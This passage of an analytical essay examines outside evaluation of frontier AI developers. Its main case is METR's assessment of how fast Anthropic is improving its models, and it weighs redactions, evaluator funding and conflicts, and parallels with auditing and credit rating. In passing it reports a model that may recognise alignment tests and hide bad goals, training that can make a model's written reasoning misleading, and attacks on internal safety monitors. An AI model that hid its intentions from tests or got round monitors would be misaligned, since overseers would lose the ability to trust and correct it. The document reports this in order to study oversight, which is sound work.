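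In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that this work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The terms were less favourable to METR because Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just narrowly defined kinds. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended significantly on that material.

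METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around 15 interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. The report came out a week after the assessment ended, so the redactions didn't cause a long delay.

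METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
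| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, published with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

METR's figure was higher than the one published with Haiku 5.5 because METR had access to newer, unreleased models and included them, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump with Claude Mythos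 and otherwise steady progress. The results for the internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

The figure of 1.4 for all developers is a reason for caution. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it could exaggerate improvement in research as a whole. And progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is.

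METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but considered that share very uncertain. If Anthropic is working at twice its earlier rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be working at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

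Staff who used the most capable internal model gave a much larger estimate of their own productivity, reporting in informal Slack polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait three weeks for a training run to finish.

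Human researchers were still in charge and used AI mostly as an assistant. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, and no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in its conclusion about bottlenecks, because its understanding of them had changed several times during the assessment.

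### What the redactions did to the evidence

Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions but redacted most of the key evidence for them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. A reader can examine the estimate of 1.9 fairly well, because METR gives its confidence interval and explains how the result changes under other methods. A sceptical reader could conclude from the same figures that the speed-up is modest, but would need to weigh the redacted evidence to judge whether METR was right to settle on two.

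The estimate of AI's share is harder to check. A reader would want to see how Anthropic's computing, staff and methods changed over the same period, and which improvements employees credited to AI. The claim about bottlenecks is even harder to check because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. That claim may be the most important for policy, since a doubling that is about to run into a shortage of data calls for a very different response from one that will continue.

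METR conceded that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions also kept it from giving more detailed estimates of acceleration, and its team had some disagreements, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Experts who have seen the evidence are harder to trust when they disagree about it, which gives readers more reason to want to see it themselves.

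Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish added that speeding up rivals would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision, though the company is still weighing the pros and cons. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

This is a good argument for withholding some information. If a particular way of using AI agents doubled Anthropic's speed, describing it in detail would probably help competitors speed up, which would hurt both safety and Anthropic's lead. But the same argument could also be used to hide a weak analysis, and a reader can't tell whether the missing pages contain a method for speeding up research or ambiguous charts that METR overinterpreted.

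CNA notes that companies also fear evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. Outside attackers are another risk. An evaluator that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, so poor security at METR could harm all of them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

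### Terms that would settle the dispute

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Those terms would resolve most of the complaints about OpenAI's programme. An evaluator should be able to choose whom to interview without telling the company, and employees should have a written promise that they won't be punished for speaking to the evaluator. The attestation rule could remain for factual claims that the evaluator can't verify, but with a deadline of perhaps two weeks and a right for the evaluator to publish a general description of any claim the company refuses to address.

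Evaluators also need some freedom to look for problems nobody has told them about, though they don't have to read every private message. A company could let them search channels about training, incidents and release decisions, and choose documents at random from the rest after staff have removed personal information. If evaluators repeatedly found safety problems in the random sample that were missing from the documents the company had selected, the agreed scope would be too narrow.

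Redactions should be limited to a short public list of categories, such as methods that would speed up a competitor or details that would help an attacker. For each redaction, the report could give the category, the conclusion it affects and whether the evaluator agrees with the redaction. METR's table already includes some of this information. Redactions made for competitive reasons should also expire. A training method worth hiding in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, and readers could then check whether the evidence had supported what METR said.

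Readers still cannot tell whether METR judged the hidden evidence correctly, so someone else outside Anthropic needs to see it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. They also suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality terms. Anthropic could use that method to show the evidence to an evaluator that had no part in this assessment.

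The second team would estimate the acceleration, AI's share of it and the likely bottlenecks before seeing METR's reasoning. It would publish only the numbers and its confidence in them, so rivals would learn almost nothing. If the team also estimated a factor of about two and found no serious bottleneck, the redactions would matter much less. If it estimated 1.2, or thought that progress would soon stall, readers would know that METR's conclusion depended heavily on who had interpreted the evidence.

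## Who pays and chooses the evaluators

A second team would be a poor check on METR's interpretation of the hidden evidence if it depended on Anthropic in the same ways. An evaluator that refuses payment from a developer can still depend on it for free computing and for access to models and staff, and the evaluator's employees may own the developer's shares or hope to work there.

### Fees and donations

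METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and is funded mainly by donations, which have grown quickly. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC. The figures aren't quite comparable, since donors may pay a commitment over several years, but METR can afford to turn down developers' money.

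METR also can't accept donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It used to be less strict, and Barnes once wrote that it was open to such donations within limits, such as keeping them below half of its funding.

Transluce still accepts donations from employees of AI companies. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, unrestricted donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue in 2025, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. It took no money from the companies themselves. Its rules allow paid evaluations, but as of November it had never done one. If some of the Anthropic donors hold shares in the company, a finding that hurt Anthropic could also leave them with less money to donate.

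Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up the evaluators. METR's supporters, for instance, include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main financier, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement in the oil industry. The comparison is only partly fair, because Tallinn has spent years warning that AI could be catastrophic, and it's hard to say how his funding would influence an evaluator.

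Anthropic pays Accenture directly. In September the two companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic described this as building capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture called it investment in "AI safety", so some of the money may go to other work. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Accenture is still free to work for other developers.

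The fees may be the smaller part of Accenture's dependence. Losing $200 million would barely affect a company with yearly revenue of about $70 billion. But Accenture has a business group of about 30,000 people whom it planned to train to use Anthropic's Claude models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches broad AI collaboration with Accenture* (2025). A damaging report on Claude could hurt that business, which gives the executives above Faculty's evaluators a reason to worry about the findings, even if the evaluators never think about it.

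According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic sets four conditions for evaluators: economic and operational independence from the company they evaluate, expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Accenture isn't economically independent of Anthropic, which is paying it. Anthropic says it is paying because the work is urgent and nobody has settled on a better system.

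Vals AI, a for-profit company, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will want a return, which an evaluator can earn from developers or from businesses deciding which model to buy. Those businesses have much less reason than developers to want favorable results.

### Access, tokens and jobs

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies still depends on them for access. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard from evaluators that they need to be careful because they want companies "to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She wonders what they avoid saying as a result. If Anthropic denied METR access, METR would lose no fees, but it would lose the material for the reports that its donors fund and its researchers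 join to write.

A developer can also put pressure on individual evaluators. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's November agreements let the company approve each member of an assessor's team in many cases. OpenAI could therefore keep out one harsh critic without ending the agreement.

Still, METR has criticized a company it depends on. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claims about the risks of automated AI research. METR thought a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. That counts against the idea that dependence silences evaluators, though hearing that its argument is weak hurts a company less than hearing that its next model is too dangerous to sell.

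Developers also give METR what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for model use. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and Barnes wrote that several companies provided free access even when METR wasn't evaluating their models. A company that withdrew its tokens could therefore slow work that has nothing to do with it. METR could make this dependence easier to judge by publishing what the tokens would have cost an ordinary customer.

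Conflicts of interest are easier to manage when they come from shares than when they come from job prospects. Transluce doesn't let anyone evaluate a developer's systems if they, their spouse or a dependant has a significant financial interest in that developer. But a researcher with no shares may still hope for a job there, and developers pay far more than nonprofits can. Barnes said that because of this pay gap, METR's fundraising limits its recruiting.

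AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, complains that it doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman reports that a METR team member was discussing a job at Anthropic during the autumn assessment of the company. Another METR researcher, Tom Cunningham, had come from OpenAI before he worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI.

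Bak-Coleman's information about the job talks comes from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist asked for. He also points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic kept its stake, a rival partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors, though he has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

### What a small staff can cover

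METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Anthropic had 3,000 employees in December 2025, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025), and has probably grown since. That is at least 60 Anthropic employees for each full-time METR employee, and METR also works with several other developers.

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks to examine one question. Six embedded evaluators who each work 46 weeks a year have 276 person-weeks, enough for about ten investigations of that size if they did nothing else. Narrower jobs take less work. For example, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's monitors.

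Six people could therefore look closely at a few training runs, test the main safeguards and check the arguments in a risk report, but they couldn't follow every decision about training and release. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag, calls such a team a pilot and wants to see whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. In security audits of large organisations, he has seen small teams find real problems wherever they had time to look, while readers took the report as assurance about the parts the teams hadn't examined.

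The Hugging Face inquiry was stretched even further. Its three investigators had 18 person-days on site between them. If each had read one message a minute for eight hours a day, they would have covered about 12% of the messages and files that OpenAI's agents had exchanged. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they thought those agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

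Small evaluation teams may only be able to keep up by using more AI. That could make them dependent on the developer in another way, if the best model for reading its records is the one they are evaluating.

### An invented example with five clients

Suppose an auditor has five clients, all AI developers, and each pays it $2 million a year. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Its costs are the same whatever it reports. It finds that one client's safeguards are inadequate and has to decide whether to say so.

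If the evaluator writes an adverse report, there is a 50% chance that the client will hire someone else. The client would otherwise have stayed for five more years, so the evaluator's expected loss is 0.5 × 5 years × $2 million a year, or $5 million.

If the auditor writes a lenient report, there is a 2% chance that someone will expose the problem and blame the auditor. It would then lose its licence and five years of fees from all five clients, a total of $50 million, and pay a $10 million fine. The expected penalty is 0.02 × $60 million, or $1.2 million.

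The lenient report is cheaper by $3.8 million. The honest report would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure were above 5/60, or about 8.3%. Raising the fine wouldn't help much, because at a 2% chance of exposure the fine would have to exceed $200 million, and a firm with $10 million in yearly revenue couldn't pay that.

Having more clients would give the auditor a stronger reason not to be lenient. If it had 50, losing its licence would cost it $500 million in fees, and the expected penalty for leniency would rise to $10.2 million, about twice what it stood to lose from the adverse report. This is one reason to expect a big accounting firm to stand up to a single client. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an auditor that specialises in them can't get 50 clients.

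Under a different rule, the developers would pay into a fund that assigns the audits by lot every year and pays the auditor $2 million for each one.

| | Developer chooses and pays | Fund pays and assigns by lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss from an adverse report | $5 million | $0 |
| Expected penalty for a lenient report | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Cheaper choice | Lenient report | Adverse report |

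An adverse report no longer affects the auditor's future work, so even a small chance of exposure is enough to make honest reporting more profitable. But the auditor still has no reason to look hard for problems. Suppose a superficial audit would save it $300,000. If the fund repeated one audit in five and withheld the whole $2 million fee whenever the auditor had missed an obvious fault, a superficial audit of a system with such a fault would lose the auditor $400,000 on average (0.2 × $2 million), which is more than it would save.

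### Evidence from other industries

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested almost exactly this change on real auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The state required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 factories under new rules for two years. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

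Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The factories they audited also cut pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

Some firms audited factories in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully on those under the new rules, so the difference didn't come only from the researchers finding more honest auditors. The new rules introduced the pool, the lottery and the repeat measurements together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

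**Credit rating.** The best evidence on how the payer affects ratings comes from the early 1970s, when Moody's charged bond issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's ratings were higher on average until Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974. Standard & Poor's ratings then rose and the average difference disappeared. The increase came from bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit.

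Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA, its top rating, in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the 2008 crisis. That alone doesn't prove bias, since many people who had nothing to gain from high ratings also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) provides stronger evidence. In a sample of 916 bundles of debt, a leading agency often gave AAA ratings to a larger part of a bundle than its own model supported. The bundles where it exceeded the model by the most later suffered the worst downgrades.

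**Arthur Andersen.** The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which should have made it easier for the firm to be strict. But Enron was a huge client for the Houston partners who handled its account. When Carl Bass, an Andersen expert on accounting rules, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron collapsed in December 2001. Andersen's clients left the next year, when a court convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

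The risk of losing everything evidently didn't keep Andersen honest, perhaps because its decision-makers didn't think about that risk or didn't expect to be caught. Other firms have received light penalties. Scholl, who expects a market for AI auditors to produce rubber stamps, notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

Andersen's case is relevant to Accenture because the people who write the reports, and the managers who promote them, could depend heavily on Anthropic as a client even though Accenture as a whole doesn't need its fees.

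The comparison with AI holds best where a developer, like Gujarat's factories, picks and pays its evaluator, wants the work to continue smoothly, and wouldn't bear most of the harm from a missed danger.

AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution audits. An engineer can go back to a chimney and measure the same pollutant against a legal limit, but nobody can do that for the chance that a model will deceive its developer. An AI evaluator can therefore be lenient without writing down a false number, by choosing an easier test or a milder word. This makes bias harder to catch and probably easier to slip into without noticing.

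Gujarat's auditors also differed from most AI evaluators because they sold a document that factories needed by law. METR's staff largely chose the job because they worry about AI, and many of its donors share that worry. If this worry distorts METR's findings at all, it might make them too alarming. An evaluator might also have trouble raising another $71 million if it found nothing dangerous for three years.

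### Who backs which remedy

Koivula and Tlaie have the most detailed plan for pooled funding. Each large developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, or $50 million to $250 million in total from five companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors who work with a single company would have to rotate after a set period, and they would have a protected way to report interference.

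Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, because she fears that AI companies will otherwise shop for evaluators the way bond sellers shopped for ratings. Anthropic says funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

Anthropic's statement is about who pays, though, and a pool would change little if the developer still decided which evaluator to let in. METR already has independent funding and depends on developers almost entirely for access alone. Assignment by a third party is therefore the more important half of Koivula and Tlaie's plan. It is also harder to achieve voluntarily, because a company has to admit an evaluator it didn't choose. Credit rating is a discouraging precedent. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign raters to certain new securities, but the final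 law left the matter to a study, and the regulator never set up the board.

The fund could pick evaluators at random from a short list of teams qualified in each subject, since a purely random draw might send a biology specialist to test a model's hacking ability. It could also let a developer reject one team for a stated reason, such as a security problem.

Disclosure has the widest support, probably because it is the least burdensome option. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a 2026 letter urging developers to rely on evaluators who disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest and keep full editorial control. Epoch AI's *Funders* is a good model because it lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date, including $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. California has taken a step in the same direction with a registry of AI auditors,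 under a law Governor Newsom signed in September.

But disclosure leaves the conflict in place and leaves readers to correct for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, describes an experiment in which advisers earned more when others overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose this incentive, and their listeners didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure is more useful when it leads to a decision, such as taking someone off a team. For example, an evaluator who is discussing a job with a developer should stop working on that developer's assessment.

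The signatories also want each developer to admit several evaluators, with the same access as its own safety staff. If two teams each have an independent 60% chance of noticing a problem, at least one will notice it 84% of the time. A team that knows another is looking at the same evidence also has more to lose by being lenient. But two teams need twice as many qualified people, who are scarce, and a company that picks both teams can still pick two that are friendly to it.

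Regulators writing the independence rules under the FRONTIER Act could adopt any of these remedies, except perhaps the pool, which would need a source of funding.

### How to tell whether evaluators are biased

None of the evidence so far shows that dependence has distorted a particular AI evaluation. METR's critical review in May suggests that dependence hasn't stopped METR from publishing criticism, but one case can't show that evaluators in general are unaffected, and people outside the companies rarely learn when an evaluator has softened its findings before publication.

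Changes between drafts could help show whether a developer has pressured an evaluator. The evaluator could send its conclusions to a third party before the developer sees them, then publish every later change with the reason for it. Some changes would correct mistakes. But if 20 changes followed a developer's comments, and 18 made the findings milder with new evidence behind only three of those, that would be a strong sign of pressure. Changes that went in both directions and usually followed new evidence would be reassuring.

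Another approach is to record how an evaluator's access changes after each report. The record would need to include proposals that developers turned down, because an evaluator that lost its access may have nothing to publish. If developers invited critical evaluators back about as often as mild ones, there would be less support for the fear that Bauer-Kahan describes.

There are far too few evaluations to compare statistically the verdicts of evaluators who depend on a developer with the verdicts of those who don't. If independent evaluators reached an adverse verdict 40% of the time and dependent ones only 20%, on similar models, a study would need roughly 80 reports from each group to have a good chance of detecting even that large a difference. METR lists far fewer model evaluations than that, and the few it did without a developer's involvement were all of Chinese models, so they don't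 offer a fair comparison.

Blind grading would provide much more evidence about bias from a few evaluations. Someone could collect 200 records of AI agents at work from several developers, remove anything identifying the company, and ask evaluators to grade how serious the misbehaviour in each one is. Half of the graders would have ties to one of the developers, such as a former job, donations from its staff or a current agreement. Some weeks later, they would all grade the records again with the names restored. If graders with ties to OpenAI then graded its agents more leniently, and the others didn't, that would be direct evidence of bias. The same data would show whether graders from groups with safety-minded donors became harsher when they saw the name of a company they distrust.

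## Whether findings change what companies do

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest achieves little if the company doesn't act on its findings. A company that does act might correct a document, fix a fault, or delay or cancel a release. Rewording a risk report takes an afternoon, while holding back a finished model could cost a developer months of sales. The public record has good examples of corrected documents and a few of fixed faults, but no clear case of a frontier developer choosing to delay or cancel the release of a finished model because of what an outside evaluator found.

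### The survey behind Anthropic's February report

The most detailed record of a finding and its effects concerns Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research because the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The company treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate those either. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

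The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Even so, three of the 16 respondents answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

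METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that following up only with employees who gave worrying survey answers could bias the result, although METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it would use the results to rule a higher safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Both might have nudged employees towards reassuring answers.

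METR's more basic objection was that showing a model can't entirely replace researchers doesn't show that the risk is low. If AI ran all the experiments and wrote all the code, progress might become dramatically faster even if people still chose the direction of research.

METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It still agreed, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in the key fields unaided, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating such a field in the months since its release.

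METR could use the second reason only because Anthropic had already released the model. A reviewer deciding before the release would have had at most METR's test results. METR says that without outside evidence it would probably have requested much more information, and would have rated some of its objections as critical if the answers hadn't satisfied it. A review before release might still have ended in agreement, but only after Anthropic produced a better argument.

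### What the updated review changed

METR began its official review of Anthropic's risk report on 6 March 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and sent a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions of the review. The original covered the risk report as it then stood, and the updated version covered the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. METR published both on 8 May and recommended that readers use the original.

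The updated review drops two objections. The first concerned a survey of five employees. Anthropic had told METR privately that one of them never directly answered the key question, so it was inaccurate to say that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR rated this a significant issue and expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer. The second, minor objection was that Anthropic had slightly overstated the software improvements by leaving out the word "modest".

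| | Original review | Updated review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presentation of the evidence | Significant issue: a missing answer counted as a "no" | No issues, assuming that Anthropic discloses the missing answer |
| Strength of the argument | Several significant issues | The same significant issues |
| Does the evidence support the conclusion? | No | No |
| Does METR accept the conclusion? | Yes, on other evidence | Yes, on other evidence |

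The expected changes would correct Anthropic's description of the survey but wouldn't improve the survey itself. METR had already complained in March that a similar sentence about the same survey in another Anthropic report somewhat overstated the results. At the end of April, the February report still had its version of that sentence.

METR wrote the updated review in anticipation of Anthropic's changes, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic made them. METR promised a further review if the final text differed in a way that affected METR's opinions. It also recorded that Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and that the company removed nothing. Allowing an outsider to publish "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" counts in Anthropic's favour, though it isn't the same as acting on the criticism.

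METR recommended a larger and more neutrally worded survey, an answer option for very low probabilities, and indicators that would give earlier warning of faster progress. Anthropic's August report discussed such indicators, but Anthropic had been monitoring the pace of its models' improvement before METR's review, so it might have included them anyway.

By May the review was also out of date, because it didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. Even a strongly negative finding would have applied to a model that customers had been using for about three months, and it wouldn't have shown whether the newer one was safe. A late review can't prevent deployment, though it can correct a company's claims and improve its next report.

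### Two reviews of the risk of sabotage

For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it hadn't trained Claude Opus 4 in ways that would make the model's written reasoning misleading. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep them but learn to leave them out of its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

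Anthropic then revised parts of its report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also explained how it had addressed such pressures in public documentation for a later model, Haiku 4.5. This is one of the better examples of outside review because METR's question led the company to discover something about its own training. METR could only partly check the result. It had permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had managed to interview only one by the time it published.

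An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Much of the drop came from Anthropic's revisions, though the company resolved some issues by supplying information privately, and the published version also included some new ones. Opus 4 was in public use throughout the review, so the findings could affect the report and future training but not the launch.

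The next review followed a similar course. Anthropic sent METR a draft report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, METR replied with a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones because of the revisions, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). For example, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument treated reinforcement learning as the main source of dangerous goals, when other stages of training might also produce them. Because METR checked the revised draft itself, these corrections are better documented than those it anticipated in May.

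The most important disagreements remained. METR thought that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and that the tests had missed some mild misbehaviour. METR was still unsure whether the model was unable to hide bad goals from the tests. It also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without a major incident.

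Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of its employees' sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and METR suggested moving towards 100%. This recommendation would be easy to follow up, because a later report could give the new percentage.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The change fits METR's criticism in March that Anthropic had relied too heavily on its alignment tests. But Anthropic was assessing more capable models by August, so its estimate might have risen anyway.

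### Faults that outsiders found

Fixing a fault makes people safer, which correcting a report may not do. In early 2026, a METR researcher attacked Anthropic's internal monitors and found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since patched. A second attack on the same monitors would show whether the patches work, but neither METR nor Anthropic appears to have published results from one.

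In this case the outsider was looking for faults in a system, so the company could fix what the outsider found. A reviewer who finds that a survey is too small gives the company less to fix. The evaluators who attacked OpenAI's monitoring last summer also found weaknesses, but they agreed to publish only a broad summary, so it is hard to tell what OpenAI fixed.

OpenAI gave a better account of its response to outside advice on gpt-oss, the model with public weights that it released in August 2025. In its documentation, OpenAI reported that outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about its safety tests and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent. It ran new experiments and clarified its text before the release, which was especially important for this model because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

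Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found problems in time for developers to fix them before launch. Evaluators who get only a few days with a model are less likely to find a fault while there is still time to repair it.

There is less evidence about other developers. Google and Meta each received a private report from METR after its spring pilot, but any changes they made as a result aren't public. METR said the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

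SecureBio's pilot review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons could become another useful case. Anthropic disclosed in that report that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. It retroactively changed its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio could check whether the new estimate is reasonable and whether similar gaps remain. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings, and it had apparently published none by early December.

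Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, can also request an outside review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and said he would have asked for one next time "at minimum".

### What Anthropic did in November

METR's November assessment, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, bore more directly on a major decision. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for automated research. A company reaches it by building a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by observing or expecting a doubling in the pace of progress that AI plausibly did much to cause.

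Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and the documents it filed with the regulator show how its position changed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 29 October | METR finishes its assessment |
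| 2 November | Anthropic says it has missed an acceleration in the past and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold |

This sequence makes it plausible that METR influenced the decision, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic already had the data that METR analysed, and securities law gave its lawyers a separate reason to update the description of its risks. Anthropic also said it based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic redacted them from the public assessment. The filing doesn't identify those future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, so outsiders can't check the decision.

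METR's staff didn't all interpret the threshold the same way. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed it by mid-July. thezvi quotes a comment on the later assessment in which METR's Ajeya Cotra said Anthropic now seemed to have crossed it. Either way, METR had been right in May to warn that AI could accelerate research before it replaced researchers. Anthropic met the threshold through acceleration while saying that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing its staff.

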